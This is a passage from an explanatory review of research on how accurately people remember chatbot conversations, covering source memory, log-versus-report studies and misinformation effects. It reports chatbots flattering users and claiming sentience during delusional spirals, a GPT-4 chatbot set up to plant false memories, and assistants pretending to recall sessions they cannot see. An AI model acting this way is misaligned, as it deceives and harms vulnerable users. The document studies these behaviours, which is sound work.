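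The error was much less common here, though. Each student had 12 ideas from other people in each condition, so they claimed only 11% to 13% of the improved ones, against 62% in the chatbot experiment. Many ideas never came to mind, and students could leave out any they were unsure of. A person giving an account can do the same, so the 62% probably overstates how often users would spontaneously claim a chatbot's idea. The error also occurs without a human partner. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. When they later tried to recall their own answers, they included some of the computer's.

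Someone reporting a chatbot's advice has to recall the other party's ideas, which seems to be harder than recalling their own. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, had pairs of people take turns solving problems and later recall either their own ideas or their partner's. People made mistakes in both tasks, but more when recalling their partner's ideas, and the mistakes increased with delay. A further experiment found that people made these mistakes because their own ideas came to mind when they tried to recall their partner's, and they did not screen them out well enough. A user trying to list everything a chatbot told them may therefore add some of their own ideas without noticing. This error has had less attention than plagiarism because most earlier experiments only asked people to recall their own ideas.

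### Reading AI text without noticing the source

People also read a lot of AI text that they don't develop into anything. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers keep track of where such text came from when nobody asks them to. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content and three had human-written content. In a surprise test afterwards, participants saw the same statements mixed with 42 new ones and said whether each was new or, if not, which site it had come from.

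Participants could choose the right kind of site because they remembered it or because they were lucky. To separate the two, the researchers used a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the result of a series of steps and estimates the probability of each step from the pattern of answers. For a statement from an AI site, the steps are:

1. The person recognises the statement, with probability $D = 0.79$.
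2. Having recognised it, they remember the exact website, with probability $c = 0.01$.
3. If they have forgotten the website, they still remember that it was an AI site, with probability $d = 0.00$.
4. If they have forgotten that too, they guess an AI site, with probability $a = 0.51$.

A person who doesn't recognise the statement may still guess that it is old, with probability $b = 0.45$, and then has to guess a site in the same way. The chance that someone assigns a recognised AI statement to an AI site is therefore

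$$c + (1-c)\,[\,d + (1-d)\,a\,] = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.51 \approx 0.51.$$

This is almost exactly what they would have scored by guessing. The estimate of $d$ has a standard error of 0.06, but even a $d$ of 0.12 would raise the result only to 57%.

Participants did slightly better with human-written statements, for which $c$ was 0.05 and $d$ was 0.12. These values give a 57% chance of choosing a human site. Participants therefore credited AI sites with 51% of the AI-written statements and 43% of the human-written ones. Since the two kinds were equally common, a recognised statement credited to an AI site had only about a 55% chance of having come from one.

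Given the values of $D$ and $b$, the model implies that participants mistook about 9% of the new statements for old ones ($0.21 \times 0.45$) and attributed roughly half of those, or about one new statement in twenty, to AI sites.

Metzger and colleagues warn that their participants may have ignored the sources altogether. The tiny values of $c$ fit this, because people who had paid attention to the screenshots should have remembered at least some of the websites. The researchers had also assigned statements to sites at random, so the content offered no clue to the source. The experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically register whether information came from an AI or a human as they read, but much weaker evidence about someone who deliberately asked a chatbot a question.

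Readers can miss an explicit label as well. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 774 German adults who had read a short nutrition text by ChatGPT. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text named ChatGPT as the writer. When asked later in the same survey whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, 58.5% of those 383 people said no, and 135 (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or an AI. The people who said no had little time to forget the label, so most of them probably never noticed it. König and colleagues acknowledge that members of an online survey panel may not have been reading very carefully, although all of them had passed two attention checks.

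The participants had also drafted a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read. Only 17 of the 569 who wrote one (3%) mentioned AI. About half had never seen a label, so the rate among those who had could be nearer 6%, which is still very low. A friend harmed by acting on a message that didn't mention AI would not know that a chatbot was involved.

### Why people remember speakers better

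Differences between the tests explain some of the gap between these results and the 96% for spoken conversation. The Nashville participants named speakers only for what they recalled, which was less than a third of what was said. As Hollins and colleagues point out, people who recall freely tend to report their strongest memories and hold back the doubtful ones. Metzger's participants had to choose a website for every statement they thought they had seen, however faint the memory. The Nashville participants would probably have made more mistakes if they had been given a full transcript with the names removed. They were also tested after 20 minutes, while Zindulka's participants waited nearly a week.

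Conversation also provides better clues about who said what. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) describe how someone can use Chris's deeper voice to remember whether Chris or Alex told a joke. Two people talking face to face also differ in where they sit and how they look. In Nashville, even the content helped, because people were discussing their own tastes, and few would confuse their favourite band with a stranger's. Trivia statements on a screen lack such clues, as do short ideas about ocean plastic, which either a person or a chatbot could have come up with.

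Advice conversations vary in how closely they resemble these experiments. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash, reads the answer and acts on it is in a situation fairly close to an ordinary conversation, because they chose to ask and did so in their own words. Such a user should do far better than Metzger's participants, although none of these experiments tested this. The experiments also give little reason to doubt users who say they talked to a chatbot at all, since that is an event with a time, a place and a purpose. They mainly cast doubt on users' memories of whether particular statements and ideas came from the chatbot.

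Other users arrive with half a plan, ask the chatbot to fill in the gaps, and then work on the result for weeks. They are much more like Zindulka's participants in the mixed conditions. The man with bromism had already decided to remove chloride from his diet when, by his account, he consulted ChatGPT. He could have thought of bromide himself, asked about it, and later sincerely remembered it as ChatGPT's suggestion. If ChatGPT did suggest it, three months of acting on the idea could have made it feel like his own, yet he still named ChatGPT. His original question would show which of them mentioned bromide first.

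### When confusion is more likely

Search engines that put an AI summary beside ordinary results are a likely cause of confusion. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that AI search may leave people with fewer clues to a source, because they no longer go from page to page and often get the relevant information already extracted. They did not test this, but it fits the framework, in which people rely on such details to tell sources apart. If the summary repeats a web page that the user also opens, the user has received the information from both and may have no way of knowing which one they believed first.

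People who use several chatbots can also confuse which one said something. Model estimates from Metzger's experiment imply that people named the exact site for about 18% of the AI statements they recognised, compared with the 17% expected from picking one of six at random. A real user has more cues than a screenshot provides, but chatbots have similar layouts and often give similar answers. Similarity between people also seems to make sources harder to tell apart. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* reports more source errors in same-sex pairs than in mixed pairs, although the difference disappeared when participants recalled both people's ideas at the same time.

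People who don't remember which source told them something may guess the one they use most. Hollins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had worked in larger groups credited more of their own ideas to others, as would happen if they guessed according to how many ideas each source had supplied. Someone who has only ever used one chatbot will usually be right to name it. Someone who uses ChatGPT daily and tried Gemini once may well name ChatGPT for something Gemini wrote, which matters a great deal if they then complain about a company. A feeling that the answer was "typical ChatGPT" isn't much reassurance. According to *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, expectations about what a source would say have opposite effects on people's memory for sources and on their beliefs about that memory.

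Psychotic symptoms may make it harder to separate one's own thoughts from a chatbot's words. Chiu, Tseng and colleagues (2016), in *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*, tested 80 psychiatric inpatients in Taiwan. An experimenter read out simple sentences, such as "Postmen deliver letters". In some, the experimenter gave only the first Chinese character of the opening noun, and the patient had to complete the noun. Later the patients had to say who had supplied each noun. Those who more often credited the experimenter with their own words tended to have more hallucinations, delusions and other positive symptoms. The correlation was moderate, and most patients were taking medication that could have affected their performance.

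Chiu and colleagues review studies of schizophrenia in which patients with hallucinations were more likely than other patients to misattribute their own words, while those with blunted emotions made more mistakes about words that someone else had supplied. None of these studies involved chatbots. But if the pattern carries over, a person with delusions could remember their own belief as something the chatbot told them, and doctors and journalists now hear such claims. The chatbot may also have encouraged the belief, as the chat logs suggest it did for the woman who thought she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT.

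## When users' accounts are set beside their chat logs, do they match?

Comparing real users' accounts of their conversations with the logs tests memory more directly than laboratory experiments do. A few studies have done something like this, with mixed results. People who say that a chatbot was affectionate, or that it reinforced their delusions, tend to have logs that support this. People are much less accurate about what kinds of request they usually make. Nobody appears to have tested whether users can recall a particular piece of advice.

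### What people say they ask for

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It studies how people bring personal questions to chatbots, such as whether to quit a job, and sorts these requests into eight roles that a user can give a chatbot. In four "oracle" roles, the user wants the chatbot to supply an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a message to send. The other four cover the same tasks but leave the judgement to the user, who might ask for a few ways of reading a text instead of asking an oracle question such as "Does this text mean that she is upset?"

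The researchers recruited 52 American adults who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants first said which roles they had given a chatbot over the past six months and ranked them by frequency. They then downloaded their chat histories and ran them through the researchers' software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each of 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026, to one of the eight roles or to none.

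Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most. If everyone had picked one of the eight roles at random, about six or seven would have been right. Participants tended to underreport oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a participant's true top three, the participant left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Participants also overestimated how often they asked for help with their own thinking. When they put a non-oracle role in their top three, it was actually in their bottom three 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles. Asking the chatbot to make a decision was the most common role in the logs but came third in the self-reports.

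Forgetting old messages doesn't explain the mismatch, because the results were almost the same when the researchers counted only the past six months. Some of the mismatch may come from Gemini's labels. Two people who labelled a test sample agreed with Gemini on 72% and 74% of the messages, and with each other about as often. Random errors should largely cancel out over hundreds of messages, but if Gemini consistently labelled borderline requests as oracular, participants would look less self-aware than they were. The researchers say they defined the roles conservatively to avoid this.

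Participants may also have understood the roles differently from the classifier. Someone who asks for a plan for the evening might see this as exploring options, while the classifier counts it as asking for a decision. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by describing the roles in plain language, such as "Tell me what to think or do". After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants agreed that it accurately reflected their use, and two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Their agreement only modestly supports the labels, because they had just looked at charts and examples chosen by the software.

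In a dispute about harm, this study casts doubt on what users say about their own side of the conversation. A user who says "I only asked what my options were" may have asked what to do. But the study tested memory for habits. Ranking eight roles correctly would take a rough tally of hundreds or thousands of messages, which nobody keeps. Someone who can't rank them might still remember one alarming exchange very well. The participants were also unusual, since of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 met the criteria and only 52 finished.

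Weaker evidence points the same way. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals about their work. In these interviews, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning it worked on tasks with them, and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation. But these were different groups of people, and the comparison is between a share of people and a share of tasks. If people who automate their work send more tasks, both figures could be right. Anthropic also points out that users may rework an answer after the chat ends, which the log wouldn't show.

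### What people say they use chatbots for

Users' accounts can differ from their logs because of how a question was asked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Only 11.8% chose companionship when they had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with their chatbot in their own words. Both answers came from the same people in the same survey, so memory can explain little of the difference.

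Of the 237 participants who also shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classified as companionship. This is consistent with the survey, since people can use a chatbot mainly for entertainment and sometimes for company. Some of the romantic conversations were role-play, which a user may reasonably think of as a story.

The 92.9% figure needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues report that only 47.8% of those who had not named companionship as their main use had such a conversation. If both figures describe the people who shared chats, at least 86% of that group must have named companionship as their main use, compared with 12% of everyone surveyed. Even so, the survey answers alone show how a complaint form that covers only the main purpose of use could mislead, by recording "entertainment" for someone whose distress came from a romantic attachment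 to a chatbot.

Self-reports seem to be more accurate about the amount of use, at least on average. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories. Voncken concluded that self-reports are a workable guide to how much people use ChatGPT, but that surveys easily miss one-line exchanges and ones with a lot of back-and-forth. The thesis compared groups without linking each person's answers to their own history, so the averages could match even if many people overestimated their use and many others underestimated it. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were generally poor at estimating how much they used AI. These findings suggest that people could forget a single brief question, even though one can be enough to produce bad advice.

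### What people say the chatbot was like

Users also make claims about a chatbot's general manner, for example that it flattered them or behaved like a lover. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) linked such impressions to users' own conversations. In November 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab showed ChatGPT users a short pop-up survey. For about 400 respondents, they also used software to label emotional cues in transcripts of spoken conversations with ChatGPT, and no researcher read the conversations.

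People who described a warm relationship with ChatGPT had warmer conversations with it, on average. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support. ChatGPT also tended to use pet names and refer to a relationship more often with users who described the chatbot in personal terms.

This is useful but limited support for users' accounts. The survey measured how people felt about ChatGPT, and someone can consider it a friend without remembering anything it said. The software analysed only voice conversations, while the survey covered ChatGPT in general. A difference between group averages also doesn't show how often individuals are wrong. A few people could have described a cold assistant as a loving companion without changing the result much.

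### People who report delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who, unlike most of the participants above, had come forward to report harm, some of them through family members. Some responded to a survey that the researchers advertised, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers reviewed the transcripts themselves and used Gemini 3 to label each message for features such as the user's delusional thinking or the chatbot's claims to be sentient.

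Moore and colleagues say they also interviewed many of the same people and that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs". This is the most direct statement anyone has made about whether people who report harm from a chatbot describe their conversations correctly. But it is a single sentence that doesn't give the number of matches and mismatches or explain what would have counted as a mismatch.

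A companion study by Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), summarized in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, presents interviews with nine people who said they had been through such an experience. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or grand theories, with strong encouragement from the chatbot. Several came to believe the chatbot was sentient. According to the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. One person said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". Neither the summary nor the poster describes checking the interviews against chat logs.

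These descriptions do fit what Moore and colleagues found in their participants' logs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. With a pattern this common, people don't need a good memory to report it correctly. If four in five messages flattered a user who could remember only three of them, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the three was flattering would be

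$$1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%.$$

John Dean's testimony about Watergate benefited from the same kind of repetition, which a suggestion that a chatbot made only once would lack.

The way the researchers recruited participants also makes agreement more likely. Participants had kept their logs and were willing to share them, and people who suspected their logs would contradict them would have had less reason to volunteer. Participants could also have reread their conversations before the interview, in which case an accurate account would be weak evidence of good memory. Some had already given their logs to journalists, and one had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse what had happened.

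Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This made sense for a study of delusional conversations, but it could have removed the clearest mismatches. Suppose 25 people say that a chatbot encouraged their delusions, and five of their logs show no delusions. After those five are excluded, all 20 remaining accounts match their logs, even though a fifth of the original accounts didn't. In the actual study, the excluded logs may all have matched their users' accounts, because the survey invited people to describe any psychological harm, not just delusions. But the remaining sample can't show how often people wrongly report that a chatbot encouraged their delusions.

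The study shows that at least some people who say a chatbot drew them into delusions are describing something that really happened in their conversations. Journalists had also investigated the events in some participants' lives and found that they had taken place. So a doctor or lawyer who hears such a story should not dismiss it as implausible, although the study is little help in judging whether a particular quotation is accurate.

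Pierre and colleagues reviewed the chat logs of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, although Moore and colleagues list this report among earlier work that did not analyse transcripts. In the logs, the woman pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life".

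If she had remembered only the encouragement, everything in her account could have been true, but it would have left out the warnings and her own persistence. We can't tell from the case report whether this happened, because the doctors don't say what she remembered before they read the logs. They combine her history and the logs in one narrative, so it is often unclear which details came from her.

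Her later relapse shows that a chatbot can feature in a delusion without having encouraged it. Three months after her first hospital stay, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. The doctors concluded that these delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Someone who heard only that she had become psychotic twice while using ChatGPT might easily have blamed it equally for both episodes.

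### What people take from an answer before they forget it

The experiment by Bean and colleagues comes closest to testing a specific piece of advice, because it measured both how often the chatbots named a relevant condition (66% to 73% of conversations) and how often participants then did (under 34.5% of responses). Even if every correct response came from a conversation in which the chatbot had named a relevant condition, the share of those conversations that led to a correct response could be at most

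$$\frac{0.345}{0.66} \approx 52\%.$$

The true share would be lower if some participants worked out the condition themselves. So in about half or more of the conversations where a chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant did not name a relevant condition minutes later.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the same models identified the conditions with 95% accuracy when researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. The success rate therefore fell by 22 to 29 percentage points when participants asked the questions, and by at least another 31 points between the chatbot's answers and the participants' conclusions. On these figures, the larger loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

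Some of this second loss may reflect suggestions that participants never noticed. A user who missed a suggestion and later said "it never mentioned gallstones" would be sincerely mistaken. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers asked participants for their own conclusions, and Science News reports that participants sometimes ignored correct diagnoses.

The transcripts also show how an accurate account can leave out the reason for a bad answer. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users, who had often left out important symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came, details that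 would probably have pointed to gallstones. A real patient could truthfully say, "I told it I had severe stomach pains and it said indigestion." Someone who heard only this would probably blame the chatbot more than someone who had read the whole conversation would.

Small differences in wording may be even harder to recover. In the two conversations about a bleed around the brain, both participants mentioned a stiff neck and a dislike of light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o sent them to hospital. The other wrote of "a terrible headache", and it told them to rest in a dark room. Weeks later, two real patients would probably both remember telling the chatbot that they had an awful headache and a stiff neck. They could remember the gist perfectly well and still forget the words that seem to have changed the advice. The answer that recommended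 rest also ended by telling the user to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, a routine line that a patient could easily forget.

These results may not carry over fully to real patients. The participants worked through invented scenarios, and Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Star, notes that people may use chatbots differently when their own health is at stake. Someone frightened by their symptoms might read an answer more carefully, or focus on the most reassuring line. Companies have also since replaced the models tested. OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which should help when users leave out symptoms. It is less clear that this would help users take in the answer.

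### Which claims the evidence covers

A single account usually contains several kinds of claim, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Claim in an account | Closest comparison with logs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person used a chatbot | Voncken, for the amount of use and only at group level | Self-reports are a workable guide to amount. No test found of whether individuals are right that they used one |
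| The topic or purpose | Zhang and colleagues | Companionship was more common in the chats than as a stated main use, but the form of the question mattered a great deal |
| The kind of request | Cheng and colleagues | 12 of 52 people named their most common one, and people under-reported asking for judgements and decisions |
| The chatbot's general tone | Phang and colleagues; Moore and colleagues | Accounts fit the logs on average, or in a selected group |
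| A specific instruction | **Empty: none found.** Bean and colleagues tested users' conclusions, not their memory of the answer | Unknown |
| The chatbot's exact words | **Empty: none found** | Unknown |
| Warnings the chatbot gave | **Empty: none found.** Pierre and colleagues report warnings from a log, but not what the patient remembered of them | Unknown |

The bromism report depends heavily on the claims in the empty rows, for which research on spoken conversation is still the best guide.

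Researchers could fill these gaps fairly easily. They could ask people to write down what a chatbot had told them a month earlier, then compare each account with the log in idea units, as Brown-Schmidt and colleagues did for speech. Privacy need not prevent this. Cheng and colleagues built software that used Gemini to label the conversations and gave the researchers only the labels and usage statistics, although participants had to agree to send their chats to Google's model. AI companies could run a much larger test. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions, though it used them to study people's experiences and expectations of AI at work. In any such test, participants would have to write their accounts before reopening their chat histories, so that they could not copy from them.

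## Can questions, retelling and news coverage change what a user remembers?

People often talk about an event soon after it happens. *Memory's Malleability* (Brown, Kouri and Hirst, 2012) cites a diary study in which people had discussed 62% of the events they recorded by the evening after they happened. A user who believes that a chatbot harmed them may tell a support group, a journalist and a lawyer, and may read about similar cases. Any of these can change what the user remembers. Suggestion alters details fairly easily. Creating a memory of something that never happened is harder, though psychologists disagree about how much harder.

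### The misinformation effect

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people film of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. The question used different verbs for different participants, including "hit", "contacted", "bumped" and "collided", and their speed estimates varied with the verb. The verb may only have helped them guess a speed they had never known. In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer asked participants a week later whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 people whose earlier question had used "smashed" said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question had used "hit".

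When misleading information about an event changes what people later report remembering, psychologists call it the misinformation effect. The effect is well established. A systematic review, *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, found it in eight of nine studies, and the ninth had a result in the same direction.

A single word in a question could matter as much when someone reports what a chatbot said. Someone who asks "When did it tell you to stop your tablets?" assumes the chatbot gave an instruction, but it may have mentioned stopping as one of several options.

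According to *Self-delivered misinformation*, misleading information has more effect when it arrives long after the event and shortly before the memory test, and when people don't notice that it conflicts with what they saw. Many chatbot users would have trouble noticing such a conflict. For example, a user who reads about a similar case three months after the chat, and sees a doctor the next day, has probably forgotten most of the chatbot's wording and has little to compare with what they read.

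### Witnesses who talk to each other

People who discuss an event can come to give similar accounts of it, an effect called memory conformity. Hope and Gabbert illustrate this in *Memory at the Sharp End* with the case of three car hire employees who met Timothy McVeigh when he rented the truck he used to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. At first, only one of them said McVeigh had come with another man. After the three talked about it, the other two also remembered details of a second person, and investigators began a costly and fruitless search for an accomplice.

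Hope and Gabbert also describe an experiment in which the two people in each pair watched a crime filmed from different angles, so each saw things the other could not. Among those who discussed the film, 71% later reported at least one of two details they had got from their partner.

Some of these people may have remembered correctly but repeated their partner's version to avoid an argument, or because they trusted it more than their own. To find out, researchers in a later experiment asked people where each borrowed detail had come from. People correctly traced about half to the conversation and said they had seen the other half themselves. Asking a user "Did you read that in the chat, or did someone tell you?" may therefore catch only some borrowed details.

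Usually no one else witnesses a user's conversation with a chatbot, but other users' stories can influence the user's memory in much the same way a fellow witness can. When that happens, their reports will agree without being independent.

### Chatbots that mislead

A chatbot supplied the misleading information in two experiments by research teams that included Loftus. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Participants then played a short game of Pac-Man. After the game, a control group of 50 had no interview, while the others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers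 had arrived on foot.

Fifty people answered these questions in a survey, and 50 typed their answers to a chatbot with a fixed script. The last 50 talked to a chatbot running GPT-4, which commented on their answers and had instructions to support the false details. If a participant accepted one, the chatbot called the answer consistent with the evidence and often elaborated on it. One participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

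Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details they accepted on average.

| Interview after the video | Accepted the same day | Accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted false details in 36.4% of their answers, more than three times the 10.8% for people who had no interview. These are percentages of answers, not of people. Because people would have made some errors anyway, only the difference of about 26 percentage points can be attributed to the interview.

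The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the extra errors with GPT-4 probably came from its replies. A human interviewer who says "Yes, other people have told us that" gives the same kind of encouragement.

By the second test the gap had narrowed, because the control group accepted nearly twice as many false details as before. Forgetting may have led them to guess more. But the first test had also asked about the false details, for instance whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and those questions may have planted some of them. If so, even a neutral question can create a false memory when it names a specific detail.

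In the second experiment, the original material was a text, which makes it a little closer to chatbot advice. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news-style article and then did nothing more, read an AI-written summary of it, or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots were honest, and others mixed false points with true ones. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, and each of the five groups had 36 people. Participants then saw 15 points, five of which were not in the article, and said whether each had appeared in it.

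People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. Participants took the test straight afterwards and had no personal stake in the articles.

In both experiments, participants misremembered a video or an article after talking to a chatbot that the researchers had set up to mislead them about it. The results show that a conversation with a chatbot after an event can change how people remember it. Neither experiment tested memory for the chatbot's own words, so the results can't show how often users misremember ordinary advice.

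People also seem to accept an AI's answers about something they saw about as readily as another person's. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) tested this with participants who studied household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes. For each question about a scene, they saw an answer supposedly from an AI or another person, then chose between two options. Participants followed both sources to a similar extent, although in the first two experiments the answers from either source were right only half the time. In the first experiment, they followed the suggestions more when they had seen the scene only briefly, and they rated their own memory as less reliable when their partner was an AI. But they chose right after seeing the suggestion, so the results may show trust in a partner more than any lasting change in memory.

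### Asking the chatbot what it said

A user who can't find an old conversation may ask the chatbot, "What did you tell me about my tablets last month?" If the chatbot has no access to the conversation, it should say so, but it may not.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that couldn't browse the web, run code or see earlier sessions. They found 450 conversations in which users seemed to expect an ability it lacked, such as memory of earlier sessions. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these, and in others it gave a qualified answer or responded as if it had complied. Among the most common mistaken expectations, it refused least often where compliance was easiest to fake. An account of an old conversation is easy to fake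 because it requires only plausible text.

Companies have since replaced those models, and many assistants now keep notes on past conversations, but these notes can also be wrong. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested several add-on memory systems and found that they tended to introduce errors when storing and updating information, which later led to wrong answers. In one example, an assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user replies that it was Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. The test concerned facts about users, so it doesn't show how well such systems preserve the assistant's own advice.

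Users may also ask leading questions, such as "Last month you told me to stop my tablets, didn't you?" Models don't always correct false statements clearly. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), when they do correct a user, they often obscure the correction by mixing it with agreement. That work tested factual errors, and there seems to be no study of how often chatbots agree with false claims about their own earlier advice. If a chatbot can't see the old conversation, its apology for the supposed advice is no evidence of what it said. The apology could still make the user more certain, as the GPT-4 chatbot's confirmations did in the robbery experiment.

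### From the first telling to the lawyer's office

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the side effects of her antidepressant. It mentions that some people stop taking the drug and advises her to see her doctor first. She stops, becomes ill and tells her husband. If he asks, "It told you to just stop?", she may come to remember the advice that way. Hope and Gabbert report that people usually conform more to friends and partners than to strangers, although at least one study conflicts with this.

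What she leaves out can also affect what she remembers. Brown and colleagues describe experiments in which recalling part of a memory made related details harder to recall later, for both speakers and listeners. If she always repeats the part about stopping and never mentions the advice to see a doctor, she may find that advice harder to remember than if she had told nobody. This could happen even if her listeners never say anything misleading.

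She might next fill in a web form with a box marked "The chatbot encouraged me to stop treatment", a description she may not have thought of herself. The form resembles the survey in the robbery experiment, whose yes-or-no questions doubled the number of false details people accepted. A form that first asked her to describe the conversation in her own words would at least preserve an account from before she saw the options.

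A user who joins a support group because she believes a chatbot harmed her would hear from people who believe they were harmed in a similar way. Hope and Gabbert review experiments on group discussions of upsetting events. People who concentrated on the facts later reported more misinformation than a control group, and people who concentrated on their feelings reported more invented details. Another person's account can also affect whom people blame. In an experiment with a simulated accident involving two men, 37% of people blamed one particular man after reading a statement from another witness who blamed him, compared with fewer than 2% when nobody had mentioned blame.

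A journalist may want a vivid story, and people tend to exaggerate when they are trying to entertain. Hope and Gabbert warn that later accounts are more likely to reflect the latest retelling than the original memory. When the woman later sees a lawyer, she may describe the version she gave the journalist. If the lawyer has heard several similar stories, they may also ask whether the chatbot did the same to her.

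News coverage can repeat one claim many times. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, showed people a 20-minute excerpt from a television drama about a bank robbery and then gave them three interviews with supposed witnesses. False details caused more memory errors when they appeared in all three interviews than when they appeared in one, whether the interviews came from three witnesses or the same one. However, an earlier experiment found more errors when people encountered the same false details in print, audio and video than when they encountered them three times in one medium. So a single widely shared case could influence many users' memories, especially if they read about it, hear it discussed and watch a video about it.

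### Parents' memories after the MMR publicity

The best-documented example of publicity changing people's accounts is the news coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The media had extensively covered a claim that the vaccine caused autism. In *Measles, mumps, and rubella vaccination and bowel problems or developmental regression*, Taylor, Miller and colleagues (2002) examined the records of 473 children with autism in north-east London and found no evidence that it did. The records also let them compare what parents had told doctors before and after the publicity.

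The parents of 13 children changed their account of when symptoms began. Before the publicity, they had often reported concerns early in the child's life, usually before the first birthday. Afterwards, they said the first symptoms came after the MMR vaccination, in some cases shortly after it.

*Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (Andrews, Miller and colleagues, 2002) compared parents of children with autism who had lost skills. Parents whose children were diagnosed after the publicity more often remembered the symptoms starting shortly after MMR than parents whose children were diagnosed before it. Two groups of parents can differ in other ways, so the 13 changed histories are stronger evidence of a change within the same family.

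We can't tell how common the change was even from those 13, because Taylor and colleagues don't say how many records contained a history from both periods. Doctors wrote the notes, and some may have started asking about the vaccine after seeing the same coverage. Parents may also have remembered the early signs but stopped thinking of them as symptoms.

The vaccination and the illness were both real, but the publicity changed the order in which these parents remembered them. The claim that the vaccine caused the illness depended on that order. A chatbot user could make the same mistake. Someone who stopped their medication on Monday and asked a chatbot about it on Wednesday might read about similar cases and then sincerely remember asking first.

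### How much suggestion can change

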